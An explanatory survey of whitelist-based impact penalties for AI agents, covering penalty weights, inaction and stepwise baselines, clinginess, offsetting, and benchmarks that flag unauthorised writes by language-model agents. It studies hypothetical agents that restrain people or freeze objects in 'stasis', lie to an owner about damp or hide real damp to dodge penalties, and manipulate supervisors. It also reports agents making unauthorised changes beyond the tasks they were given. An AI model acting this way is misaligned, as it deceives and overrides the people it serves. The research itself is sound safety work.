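Suppose the vase is back on the robot's way to the mill, so that a loaf earns 10 points by the straight route and 8 by the detour. The robot spares the vase only if the penalty weight is above 2. If the three baking transitions are missing from the list, the robot bakes by the detour only if three penalties total less than 8, which requires a weight below about 2.67. With those transitions missing, the robot therefore bakes the loaf and spares the vase only if the weight is between 2 and about 2.67.

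Designers commonly start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. A designer who starts at 10 and lowers the weight by 3 each time will try 10, 7, 4 and 1. The robot does nothing at the first three weights, but at 1 it bakes the bread and breaks the vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warn of this jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour. They cite Armstrong and Levinstein, who noted that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely.

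With a whitelist, adding missing entries is a better remedy than using a smaller step. Once the designer adds the three baking transitions, any weight above 2 works. So when lowering the weight seems to be the only way to get an idle agent to act, the designer should first look for missing entries.

No single weight helps if the penalty treats different harms as equal. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the total mass of its waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. A high weight makes it shut the plant down, and a low one risks a toxic release. If the recogniser can tell the products apart, a whitelist can do better because the designer can allow harmless ones such as oxygen. But the controller would still treat all the unlisted products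 as equally bad.

Giving each transition its own weight would solve this, but someone would have to choose the weights. A million are too many to set by hand, so most transitions would share a high default, with lower weights for a few trivial ones and higher weights for a few serious ones. The default depends partly on how much the designer trusts the task reward. Turner and two colleagues later loosely described the weight of an impact penalty as the designer's belief about how badly wrong the reward might be.

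### Adding context, limits and levels

The natural way to stop an entry for cracking eggs from also applying in a shop is to tie it to a context, for example "egg to cracked egg, in this kitchen, for a meal". Each condition multiplies the number of entries. Allowing tiles to be repainted from any of ten colours to any other takes 90 entries, and 1,800 if permission depends on which of 20 rooms the tile is in. The same recordings then have to cover far more cases, so the list has more gaps. The recogniser must also identify the context, which can depend on facts a camera can't capture, such as who owns an egg.

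Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) consider permissions with conditions attached. A user might let the robot move boxes a short distance, or leave inner doors open as long as the outer door stays shut. It can also be useful to let the robot change something if it restores it before finishing. Planning becomes slower because the robot has more combinations to consider. Ten features that are each allowed or forbidden combine in 1,024 ways, and adding "allowed if restored" as a third possibility raises that to 59,049. The robot can simplify planning by treating a door as one it must close even when it could leave it open, which is always safe and may add only one step.

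A limit on number can keep the agent from stripping the garden. The agent gets no penalty for the first q flowers and the normal penalty for each one after that. Turner also mentioned a quota, but based it on how many such changes would have happened without the agent. The designer could set q to the highest count in any recording. With 20 recordings of similar work, the chance that the next job legitimately needs more than q is at most 1 in 21. But if the list has 30 such limits and the counts are independent, up to 77% of jobs will legitimately need to exceed at least one.

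Limits also complicate learning, because the penalty for cutting another flower depends on how many the agent has already cut, so the agent has to keep count. Five limits of ten each would multiply the number of states in a table of Q values by 11⁵, or 161,051. A limit per job also doesn't keep the total effect small across a thousand jobs or a hundred robots.

The commenter who suggested grading objects by how freely an agent may treat them hoped this would reduce missed opportunities, but admitted that, for virtually every function, someone would have to define what it means for an object to keep working, or teach this to the system. The commenter suggested machine-readable tags on common objects to help. Turner suspected the system would guess the wrong functions for new objects and miss even more opportunities. He also thought the work of verifying that a design is safe grows with the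 square of its number of parts, because each part must work properly with every other. A design with five parts (contexts, limits, levels, questions and separate weights) would have ten pairs to check.

### Asking a person

An agent can ask for permission that applies only to its current task, as well as asking to extend the list permanently. This avoids Shah's dilemma because the person does the generalising. A yes to "May I repaint any tile in any colour?" can replace 90 entries without allowing any changes to traffic lights.

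Questions take up people's time, so it matters which ones the agent asks and in what order. In the office example, Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method never asks about the third box or the outer door, because no best plan would change them whatever the user said about the rest. Their 2020 paper shows why order matters with an example in which two routes lead to a switch. Both cross a shared feature, which we can picture as a carpet, and each also crosses a carpet of its own. The user is 50% likely to allow dirt on the shared carpet and 60% likely to allow it on each of the others. If the robot first asks about one of the carpets most likely to be allowed, it needs 2.24 questions on average to find a permitted route or establish that none exists. If it first asks about the shared carpet, it needs only 1.7, because a "no" there rules out both routes.

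Finding the best order is slow, taking about 41 seconds per question in a test with 14 carpets, though quicker rules of thumb did nearly as well. The advantage of these methods over an idle robot is that the robot tells its user when no safe plan exists. Zhang, Durfee and Singh point out that a robot could otherwise satisfy a ban by staying where it is.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans suggest that an agent ask for feedback when the penalty is high, particularly when it conflicts with a high task reward. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lists demonstrations, corrections, critiques and rankings among the possible forms of feedback, and argues that relying on a single form makes learning less efficient. The car approaching the pedestrian can't use this approach because it has no time to ask.

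| Symptom | Likely cause | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is idle, but works when the penalty weight is zero | The task needs unlisted changes | Add all the entries the task needs, then set the weight |
| Agent makes long detours around trivial changes | Trivial and serious changes cost the same | Lower the weight for the trivial ones |
| Agent refuses many near-identical changes | Classes are finer than the permission people have in mind | Ask one question that covers the group |
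| A listed change does harm in a new place | The entry has no context | Tie it to a place, owner or purpose |
| A listed change happens far more often than in the recordings | The entry has no limit | Set a limit and review it |
| Listed changes add up to damage | Something that matters happens between the steps | Make the second step depend on it |
| Agent does damage and pays the penalty | The reward outweighs the penalty | Raise the weight, or ban that change |

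## Deciding which changes the agent answers for

In a 2019 test case for impact measures by AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, a robot folds laundry while its owner eats sushi in the next room. The robot should keep folding. But eating the sushi makes it disappear, and if the whitelist lacks that transition, a rule that only listed changes may occur gives the robot a reason to stop the meal. Filan expected whitelisting to struggle with this case.

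The penalty covers every unlisted change between one time step and the next, whoever made it. Say the plate holds eight pieces of food and the robot loses 5 points for each one eaten. It loses 40 points if it lets the owner finish, but perhaps only 3, for the steps involved, if it takes the plate away. The laundry earns only 10 points, so the meal affects the robot's score more than its own task does.

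Adding the transition from sushi to no sushi to the whitelist would let the owner eat the meal, but it would also let the robot throw the sushi away. People do many things at home that they wouldn't want a robot to do for them, such as tearing up letters or cutting their hair. One list can't permit a change for the owner and forbid it for the robot, so the designer needs a way to decide which changes the robot answers for.

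### Clinginess and stasis

Turner called an agent clingy if it avoids making changes itself and also stops other people from making them. He acknowledged in his original post that agents with a whitelist were clingy. These agents also have a reason to prevent natural changes. If the list lacks the transition from ripe fruit to rotten fruit, a robot avoids a penalty by putting the fruit in the freezer.

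Preventing all the changes at once may take less effort than preventing them one at a time. If a household makes 20 unlisted changes a day and the robot loses 5 points for each, it loses 100 points a day. Locking every cupboard might add 300 points in step penalties, which the robot would recover in three days. Locking up the people might add even fewer, since they make most of the changes.

Turner described how an agent could put objects in "protected stasis", where nothing can happen to them, and then pursue the task around them. A penalty based on classes doesn't discourage this, because a cup in a locked cupboard is still classed as a cup and a person behind a locked door is still classed as a person. Turner thought stasis might not be a problem if the task reward were nearly right and the penalty weight suited that reward.

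Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, considered clinginess the most damning fault Turner had listed. In his comments on Turner's post, he argued that a safeguard should not make an AI that already has the right goals behave worse. Whitelisting fails this test badly because it gives such an AI a reason to reduce everyone's impact, and a very capable AI might install restraints everywhere it could reach.

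Turner traced the fault to a mistaken assumption. He thought whitelisting comes close to what designers want, at any level of capability, if the agent is alone in its environment, as it was in his grid worlds. When people are also present, restricting their freedom is itself a side effect, and the whitelist has no entry or penalty for it.

### Paying only above a quota

Victoria Krakovna suggested using the inaction baseline, so that the agent pays for an unlisted change only if it would not have happened by default. Turner's post had already sketched a version with quotas. For each unlisted transition c, let n(c) be the number of times it happens while the agent acts, and n₀(c) the number of times it would have happened had the agent done nothing. The penalty becomes

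P = Σ max(0, n(c) − n₀(c))

where the sum runs over all unlisted transitions. The owner eats eight pieces of sushi whether or not the robot folds laundry, so the robot pays nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the effect of the baseline in a small grid world with a sushi restaurant. Instead of a whitelist, they used penalties for reducing what the agent can still reach or achieve. A belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. The agent knocked the dish off when the reduction was measured from the starting state, but left it alone when the reduction was measured from the inaction baseline.

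The quota requires a forecast of what would have happened, and forecasts of people's behavior involve chance. If the owner breaks cups at random, averaging two a month, there is a 32% chance that they will break more than two in a given month. An idle robot with a quota of two would be penalized for an average of 0.54 cups a month, or 2.7 points at 5 points each. It could avoid most of that penalty by locking the cupboard, so it is still slightly clingy. The designer can remove this incentive by comparing expected numbers and penalizing the robot only if its actions raise the average above two.

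Quotas also pool changes regardless of who causes them or which objects they affect. If the robot keeps the owner away from the cupboard, the owner breaks no cups and the robot can break two without penalty. A quota for each cup would stop the robot from breaking one cup in place of another, but it would need a much more detailed forecast.

"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the robot stands idle in the hall or that nobody ever switched it on. Turner pointed out that if an AI did nothing, people would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another. The forecast of what happens if the first AI does nothing would then include the replacement's effects, so the first AI could cause the same effects without answering for them.

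Turner looked further because the inaction baseline still penalizes an agent for how people react to what it does. An agent that cures a patient, for example, incurs a penalty for every cup the patient later breaks. Turner expected such an agent to cure people of cancer and then put them in stasis.

### Letting people react

Two weeks after his first post, Turner published *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, which compares ways of deciding what an agent is responsible for. Write effects(H, M) for all the immediate and later effects when the person follows policy H and the machine follows policy M. The plain inaction baseline charges the machine for

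effects(H, M) − effects(H, nothing)

that is, for effects that appear in the first outcome and not in the second. Turner changed the second term. The machine still does nothing in the comparison, but the person behaves as if they had seen it carry out M.

Suppose the robot finishes the laundry early, and the owner uses the free time to bake a cake. Under the plain baseline, the owner would still be folding shirts, so the robot is penalized for every egg the owner cracks. In Turner's revised comparison, the owner believes the laundry is done and bakes the cake in the baseline too, so the cracked eggs appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

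This works only if the machine's earlier actions don't affect what the person is able to do. Turner gave the example of a machine that pushes a vase to the left, within reach of a person who then decides to break it. In the comparison, where the vase stays out of reach, the person tries to break it and fails. The broken vase therefore appears only in the real outcome, and the machine is penalized for the person's decision. The cured patient poses the same problem, because a dead patient can't behave as if they had been cured.

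### Comparing one action at a time

Turner's final version examines each of the machine's actions separately. For step t, it simulates two futures. In one, the machine carries out the first t steps of its plan and then stops. In the other, it stops one step sooner. Any effect that appears only in the first future must be due to action t. The machine pays for that effect only if it also appears in the outcome of the whole plan, at the same moment. In symbols, it pays for

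effects(whole plan) ∩ ⋃ₜ [effects(first t steps) − effects(first t − 1 steps)]

where ∩ keeps only the effects found on both sides, and ⋃ₜ collects the differences from every step.

Turner added the condition about the whole plan because he spotted a flaw in his first attempt. If a machine pushes a vase off a table and then catches it, interrupting the plan between those two actions would leave the vase broken, so the push seems to cause a breakage even though the vase never breaks. The table covers this case and three others.

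| Plan | Robot does nothing | Robot stops after its first action | Whole plan | Robot pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the vase and catches it | Whole | Broken | Whole | No |
| Drops the vase and leaves it | Whole | Broken | Broken | Yes |
| Pushes the vase aside, and a person breaks it | Whole | Whole | Broken | No |
| Puts the vase on a belt that tips it onto the floor | Whole | Broken | Broken | Yes |

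The result for the pushed vase depends on what the simulated person does. If the person carries on after the robot stops, they see the vase within reach and break it, and the robot is penalized. Turner intended the robot to avoid this penalty, which requires the person to stop at step t in both futures too. His notation allows this because it defines a policy that ends after t steps for either player. But the belt has to keep running, or the robot would also escape the penalty in the last row.

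The method therefore has to separate agents, which make their own choices, from everything else. Turner listed this among his assumptions and thought it would be hard to do reliably. If a dog knocks over the vase that the robot pushed aside, the robot is penalized only if the dog counts as part of the room rather than as an agent. Krakovna wanted to extend the human side of the formula to any process that can react to the machine. That would protect the dog from interference, but if the designer included too many processes, the robot would also escape the penalty for what the belt does.

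The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan, not with the number of people, so a plan of 40 steps needs at most 80. Each simulation has to be right, because Turner assumed that the agent could perfectly predict both the people around it and the results of its own actions. A robot that catches a falling vase 95% of the time should receive a twentieth of the penalty for dropping it. Even a robot that juggles vases perfectly will break them if someone switches it off while they are in the air. Turner later wanted impact measures to penalise plans that would be harmful if interrupted, but his check on the final outcome does the opposite.

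### Harm that arrives late

In his comments on the first post, Demski argued that an agent penalized only for the immediate effects of its actions incurs no penalty if every vase falls over after it finishes the course. If it is also penalized for distant effects, it may try to hold everything still or make the world look as if it had never done its task. Turner hoped that an agent penalized only for its own effects could safely look far ahead.

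Krakovna doubted that the step-by-step version would catch delayed effects. In her example, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the belt breaks it a few time steps later. By then the comparison also starts with the vase on the belt, so the vase breaks in both futures and the agent isn't penalized. The agent would be penalized only if the whitelist left out the transition from "vase near belt" to "vase on belt". In a vase factory, however, the agent needs that transition to move vases to the next stage of manufacture, so whoever built the whitelist would have to know where each belt led.

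Turner replied in the discussion of the sequel that both simulations run on indefinitely after the machine stops, a detail he had left out of his post. So when the agent puts the vase on the belt, the first future already includes the broken vase, and the agent is penalized once, for that action. This resolves the belt example if the agent can predict what the belt will do.

Krakovna also worried about effects too intricate to predict. An agent penalized only for consequences it can foresee has a reason to achieve its goals through ones it can't, by using whitelisted changes to start long chains of events. Turner agreed that modelling such chains was demanding. He had wanted to solve the problem for an agent with unlimited computing power and then reassess.

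Requiring effects to match at the same moment leaves another gap, even with a perfect predictor. Suppose the robot puts the vase on the belt, where it would break at step 4, but the owner then slows the belt and the vase breaks at step 5. The simulation of the robot's action shows a breakage at step 4, which never happens. The simulations of later steps all include the slower belt, so they show no difference. Under the reading that excuses people's choices, the robot receives no penalty, although the owner only delayed the damage. Allowing approximate matches would close this gap, but the designer would have to decide how close a match must be.

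### Undoing good results

Turner had claimed that whitelisting avoids offsetting, the undoing of a rescue once the reward is in, and Krakovna was not convinced.

He was right about the simplest case. With a quota, the agent gets no penalty for taking a doomed vase off a belt, so it has no reason to put the vase back. But if someone later fills the vase with flowers, and the list lacks the transition from empty vase to full vase, the agent is penalized for a change that would never have happened in the baseline. The agent can avoid that penalty by breaking the vase, because the quota allows one breakage. The designer could add the missing transition to the list, but Krakovna thought it would be hard to cover every such consequence.

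The step-by-step version does better here. It doesn't penalize the agent when a person arranges the flowers, because that is the person's own choice. It does penalize the agent for putting the vase back on the belt, because that causes the vase to break.

### Restraint or manipulation

Not penalizing the agent for other people's choices solves clinginess, but it also lets the agent avoid penalties by getting people to do its "dirty work", as Turner put it. The agent might threaten them or coerce them more directly.

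Suppose an internal wall blocks a robot's usual route. The robot gains 10 points if the wall is removed but loses 15 if it knocks the wall down itself, so it leaves the wall alone. It could instead get the owner to remove the wall by falsely saying it is full of damp, and lose only 1 point for the effort. If the penalty exempts the owner's choices, the lie gains the robot 9 points overall. If the penalty also covers the owner's reaction to the robot, the lie loses 6 points, so the robot doesn't tell it.

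Suppose the robot uncovers a patch of real damp while cleaning a different wall, one whose removal would gain it nothing. The owner would want the wall down. A robot penalized for the owner's reaction would lose 15 points, but it can avoid that penalty by painting over the patch, which loses it 1 point. So the rule that removes the robot's reason to lie about the first wall also gives it a reason to hide real damp.

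Turner suspected that this trade-off was fundamental. An agent that answers for everything people do has a reason to take away their freedom, but one that does not answer for their actions is safe only if nobody can corrupt them. Filan later turned these two dangers into test cases. In the first, an AI foresees that its supervisor will ask for something drastic tomorrow, such as an ice age, and can manipulate the supervisor into asking it to lay the table instead. In the second, an AI could talk people into building destructive nanobots for it. As far as Filan knew, every published impact measure, in its standard form, passed the second test and failed the first.

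Krakovna questioned whether penalizing an agent for people's reactions would lead it to put them in stasis. Stasis is a very large effect, and an agent penalized for it might just avoid undue influence. She proposed a different trade-off, in which the plain inaction baseline discourages manipulation but can lead to offsetting, while the stepwise comparison discourages offsetting but can lead to manipulation. She wondered whether some combination could avoid both.

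For a whitelist, her first point depends on whether the penalty can count the effects an agent prevents. Turner did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to offset. He considered dropping the whitelist and penalising any difference between the changes that happen and those that would have happened. Taking away the sushi would then incur a penalty for eight missing changes. But he thought this measure would lock people into a particular history of the world, and Krakovna showed that it would still encourage offsetting. If the agent deflects an asteroid, it is penalised for everything people do afterwards, because in the baseline they are dead.

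Another approach would be to penalise manipulation directly, but Turner could not find a way to do this without making value judgements. Suppose one machine forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase, and another moves a vase that someone then chooses to break. In both cases the machine acts first and a person breaks the vase, so telling them apart requires a view about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

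Turner had a hunch that a better formula might use something like the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Each participant's share is the average difference they make across every order in which the participants could have joined. If the vase breaks only when the robot moves it and the person strikes it, each is half responsible, so the robot would receive half the penalty. The calculation gives the same half for an innocent push, where it seems too much, and for a threat, where it seems too little. Turner did not develop the idea. He ended slightly more pessimistic than he had begun, though he still thought it quite possible that he had missed a better formulation.

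### Baselines since 2018

Later researchers mostly used a simpler version of Turner's comparison called the stepwise inaction baseline. It compares the state after each action with the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing at that step, and it doesn't check the final outcome. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines, and this was the only one with which the agent neither stole the sushi nor returned the rescued vase to the belt, whichever measure of change they combined it with. To catch delayed harm, they added "inaction rollouts", which simulate what follows if the agent does nothing further.

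They also found a weakness in using inaction as the baseline. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash and spill the coffee, so an agent driving it is not penalized for spilling the coffee itself. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to define such a baseline separately for each task.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines interference. An agent has a reason to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the side-effects term left, some policy scores higher than the default policy. An unmodified whitelist fails this test, because a robot with no laundry to fold still gains by taking the sushi. A whitelist with quotas passes if events are deterministic, because doing nothing then incurs no penalty. It fails in the example of the randomly broken cups, where the robot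 gains by locking the cupboard. The paper's proof that its own method avoids interference also covers only deterministic environments.

The same paper describes a case that the stepwise baseline handles badly. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the broken vase. Once the door is open, the breakage is part of the default outcome, so closing the door does not cancel the penalty. The paper recommends running the comparison from the start of the episode instead, which gives the agent a reason to close the door but brings back the incentive to undo good results.

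Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still unsolved. The agent should close the door but not return the vase to the belt, and existing baselines either allowed both or discouraged both. They suggested using a causal graph of the environment to identify the consequences of completing the task, then forbidding the agent to undo those consequences while letting it undo other effects. They also objected to rollouts in which the agent does nothing further, because an agent that jumps could not plan its landing.

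Turner's 2018 comparison handles these cases correctly when worked through by hand. Opening the door leads to a broken vase in the simulation, but the robot is penalized only if the vase is broken in the final outcome, so closing the door removes the penalty. A jump followed by a safe landing is treated like a drop followed by a catch. The robot is still penalized for returning the rescued vase to the belt. These results depend on checking the final outcome, which the stepwise baseline doesn't do. However, the penalty for an action can't be calculated until the whole plan is known, so the method suits an agent that plans ahead better than one that learns from a reward after every step. The check also doesn't address manipulation.

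Work from 2025 and 2026 has kept the same basic comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline because that baseline doesn't penalise inaction or penalise one action repeatedly.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that such a baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for how well the agent ought to perform. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) also compare each action with a designated cautious one, such as deferring or doing nothing, and adjust the penalty weight as results come in.

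*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) describes a way to learn which future events a single action makes more or less likely, relative to a reference, when the agent follows a fixed policy afterwards. A whitelist could penalize every unlisted transition that becomes more likely. If an action raises the chance of a broken vase ten steps later from 2% to 30%, the increase is 0.28, or about 0.1 after discounting at 0.9 per step. Because the method compares probabilities, the whitelist would not penalize the robot for cups that the owner breaks by chance. And because the agent keeps acting after the first step, it can land a jump it has started. But the future events include people's reactions, and the designer still has to decide whether to penalize the robot for those.

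*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a problem similar to the pooling problem. It counts an individual as harmed if the chosen action leaves them worse off than an alternative would have, even when the action is better on average. By that standard, a robot that saves one person's vase and breaks another's has harmed the second person. But nobody can observe both outcomes for the same vase, so the robot would have to estimate one of them.

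Some protection against restraint can come from outside the penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks keeping the off switch within people's reach and keeping impact low strictly above the task reward. An agent built this way could not gain task reward by locking its owner away from the switch. It might still take the sushi, because losing dinner doesn't stop a person from reaching the switch.

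None of this work removes the trade-off that Turner described. Better baselines settle the belt and door cases, and better models make the comparison easier to calculate. But whether to penalize a robot for its owner's reaction to something it did still depends on whether the robot informed or manipulated the owner, and a list of object transitions doesn't record that difference.

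## Checking changes in software against an allowed list

A program can look up what has changed in software, whereas a robot has to work out what has changed in a room from camera images. Files, database rows and settings are already separate objects of known types, and most have a permanent identifier. If a program copies a database before the agent starts and again when it finishes, it can compare the two copies to find every row that was added, deleted or altered.

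Comparing snapshots of software state avoids several problems that arise with a camera. A row missing from the second snapshot is gone, whereas a vase missing from a second camera image may only be out of view. Comparing the files on a hard drive also reveals erasures that a camera would miss.

### Two snapshots of a calendar

Suppose someone asks an agent to move Thursday's budget meeting from 10:00 to 14:00. The agent moves it and also deletes a contact. The whitelist's only entry lets the agent change the times of calendar events. The designer has also told the program to ignore "last modified" fields, because the database updates them automatically.

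| Object | Before | After | On the list? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 41, start time | 10:00 | 14:00 | Yes | 0 |
| Event 41, last modified | Monday | Tuesday | Ignored | 0 |
| Contact 17 | Present | Absent | No | 1 |

The penalty P is the number of changes that no entry covers, so here it is 1. If moving the meeting earns 10 points and the penalty weight is 5, the agent scores 5 instead of 10. The check doesn't have to compare class beliefs or discount flicker.

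The list can still be too broad or too strict. This entry would also let the agent move any other meeting in the calendar, but someone would have to write a new list for each request if the entry covered only event 41. If the agent deletes the old event and creates a new one at 14:00, the calendar looks right, but the comparison shows a deletion and an addition, neither of which is on the list. The owner might not care, or might be annoyed to lose the replies attached to the old event.

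If the list lets the agent edit a document's text, the agent can replace a contract with nonsense without being penalized. The snapshots contain both versions, so a person could spot the damage, but a rule that specifies only which field may change would not detect it.

In a shared database, the comparison also includes changes that colleagues made in the meantime, so the clinginess problem returns. A log of which account made each change would distinguish the agent's changes from theirs, provided the agent has its own account.

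### Tests that fail an agent for extra changes

Researchers already use comparisons like this to test language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling other programs. AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. *ProST* (2025) describes it as 750 tasks across 250 scenarios, in which a program checks the final state of the database against assertions written by hand. Some of these checks look for unexpected changes. AppWorld therefore lists effects, regardless of which calls the agent made to produce them.

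In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) apply the idea more strictly. They built copies of four workplace services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and wrote 224 tasks for them. Each run starts from an identical private copy, so the agent caused every difference between the snapshots. An assertion specifies the kind of change, the table it affects, conditions on the fields and how many such changes to expect. The agent fails the task if it makes any change that no assertion covers, unless the change affects only ignored fields such as timestamps.

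In one task, the agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled one and tag the other. A general whitelist entry for deleting files would let the agent delete either copy. An assertion for this task can specify the misfiled copy, and its expected count of one also stops the agent from deleting more. Assertions require the agent to make the changes they describe, while a whitelist only permits them.

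Language models drafted the tasks, the starting data and the assertions, and people then reviewed and edited the tasks. Without documentation for the services, nine models each passed between 29% and 76% of the tasks. A run can fail because the agent missed its goal or because it changed something else, so the pass rate doesn't show how often agents make extra changes.

A snapshot covers only what its designer chose to store. Pysklo and colleagues left notifications out of their copies because they considered them irrelevant to the evaluation. For the budget meeting, the notification might matter more than the calendar row, since it could reach a dozen people and nobody can take it back.

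### How often agents make extra changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures extra changes separately from task success. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks built from 47 templates. For each task, the researchers listed the writes (calls that change something) the user had authorised, by tool, action, object and fields. A program extracts every successful write from the record of the run, replays the writes to see whether the agent reached its goal, and flags any that aren't on the list. The only automatic exception lets the agent mark a message as read when it also does something else with that message, such as replying to it.

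In one task, the agent has to answer a client's complaint about a software timeout. There is an open ticket about the same complaint in another system. The list allows only a reply to the client, but four of the eleven models tested also added a comment to the ticket. In another task, the agent has to move a review to 11:00. Outside partners are due to attend, and sending them new invitations is unauthorised.

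The agents made at least one unauthorised write in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate varied widely between models that were about equally good at the tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Newer models have since replaced both.

In the paper's headline result, 12.8% of successful runs (252) included unauthorised writes. This figure overstates the problem a little, because in 192 of those runs the request was ambiguous, for example because two emails fitted the description, and the agent should have asked before changing anything. Tasks with ambiguous requests have no goal conditions, so the program counts every attempt at them as successful. Among successful runs with a clear request, 4.1% included an unauthorised write. The researchers also designed the tasks as traps, so the rate in ordinary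 office work is probably lower.

Extra writes were about twice as common when the target belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, as when it stood alone or only involved outside recipients. On the clear tasks, 70% of the flagged writes affected an object that the user had not authorised the agent to change at all.

Three people who had not written the benchmark judged 106 possible writes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. In the other six cases, the program was too strict, flagging writes that most of them would have allowed. They reached no clear majority on the remaining 28. Even with exact records, the hardest part of the job is still deciding what a request permits, because people disagree about it.

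The researchers also told three of the models to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside the organisation or to anything the user had not named. This cut the share of runs with unauthorised writes by 52% to 71%, but the models reached their goals 13 to 17 percentage points less often. Between 5% and 12% of runs still included an unauthorised write, because an instruction doesn't force a model to comply. A program that checked each write before carrying it out could block the rest.

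### Learning normal behaviour from system calls

Researchers can write an allowed list for each of 200 test tasks, but nobody will write one for every new request an assistant gets, so a practical system probably has to learn most of its list.

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues learned an allowed list for ordinary programs by recording their system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. The list contains actions, stored as which calls follow which within a short window. They ignored the calls' parameters, so the list records that a program opened a file but not which file.

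In their example, a normal run makes the calls open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (mmap makes a file available in memory, and getrlimit looks up a resource limit.) For each call, the system records which calls came one, two and three places later. Suppose the fourth call in a new run is open instead of mmap. The system finds four mismatches. For example, open never came directly after another open in the normal run. The new run contains 18 pairs of calls up to three places apart, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

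They applied this to sendmail, a program that delivers email. They constructed 112 messages that varied in length, content, forwarding and other ways, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the list had about 1,500 entries, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other programs were easy to tell apart from sendmail, with mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32%. Successful break-ins through sendmail had rates between 0.3% and 4.2%.

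Further normal runs produced almost no mismatches. This is weak evidence about false alarms in everyday use, because Forrest and colleagues had built the list by sending normal messages and adding every mismatch to it.

Two years later, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) measured false alarms on real work in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*. They recorded 2,766 print jobs on 77 computers at MIT over two weeks, this time listing exact sequences of ten calls. They took these records to be free of attacks on the printing program because the one attack they knew of needs 1,000 print jobs in quick succession, and the system never handled more than 200 in a day.

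They built lists from 700 jobs chosen at random and tested them on the others, with the threshold set so that the system still caught the known attack. The system gave about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the number of training jobs halved the rate. When they used the earliest 700 jobs instead, the system gave only six false alarms. Three came from a missing file that the program needed to reach the printer, and three from printing a file through a link to it. The missing-file alarms were arguably useful, because those jobs had probably not printed.

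A list learned at one site may fit another badly. Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the same printing program at the University of New Mexico and at MIT. At one of the sequence lengths they compared, the two sites shared only 141 sequences, which was 40% of New Mexico's list and 29% of MIT's.

These systems only raised alarms. Somayaji and Forrest later built a system that delays or aborts unusual system calls on its own (*Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*).

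### Learning permissions for language-model agents

Researchers have also long extracted access rules from logs. *VEPA* (2026) mentions examples from 2014 and 2018 and notes that overly permissive rules are a central concern when logs are sparse.

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns rules for language-model agents from ordinary runs. Its list of allowed actions covers which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what inputs. The system groups similar inputs and uses a language model to turn each group into a text pattern that future inputs must match. It also learns limits on things like processing time and hour of the day.

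They tested the system on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent, after training it on 60 ordinary runs of each. In 80 further ordinary runs, it wrongly blocked eight. Four of these had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other four followed a sequence of steps that was missing from the training runs. The system flagged all six further runs in which the model itself made a mistake on an ordinary request, such as inventing file names. It also caught 18 of 20 runs with deliberate rule violations, but with so few trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 1% to 32%.

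More recordings made these rules stricter. After ten runs, the pattern for a file-writing tool accepted any text, and after 60 it was much narrower. A whitelist of transitions does the opposite, because each new recording can only add entries. The difference comes from the generalising step, which infers patterns that are too broad when it has only a few examples.

Even with many examples, it can infer a bad rule. Abaev and colleagues describe one learned rule as restricting an agent to text files in two folders, but the pattern they print includes a third alternative that matches any path without spaces, so it would accept nearly any text file under the agent's working folder. The same rule is oddly strict about time, allowing reading only between 07:33 and 20:25, presumably because the recorded sessions fell between those times.

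*ActGov* (2026) instead has a language model draft a list of permitted actions from descriptions of the tools. It then uses ordinary runs to find rules that are too strict and observed attacks to find missing conditions.

### Listing actions or listing effects

| System | What it lists | Where the list comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Effects | People wrote it for each task |
| Pysklo and colleagues | Effects | Language models drafted it for each task, and people reviewed the tasks |
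| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Actions | Researchers specified it for each task |
| Forrest and colleagues | Actions | Learned from 112 constructed messages |
| Abaev and colleagues | Actions | Learned from 60 ordinary runs per application |
| *ActGov* | Actions | A language model drafts it and revises it against recorded runs |

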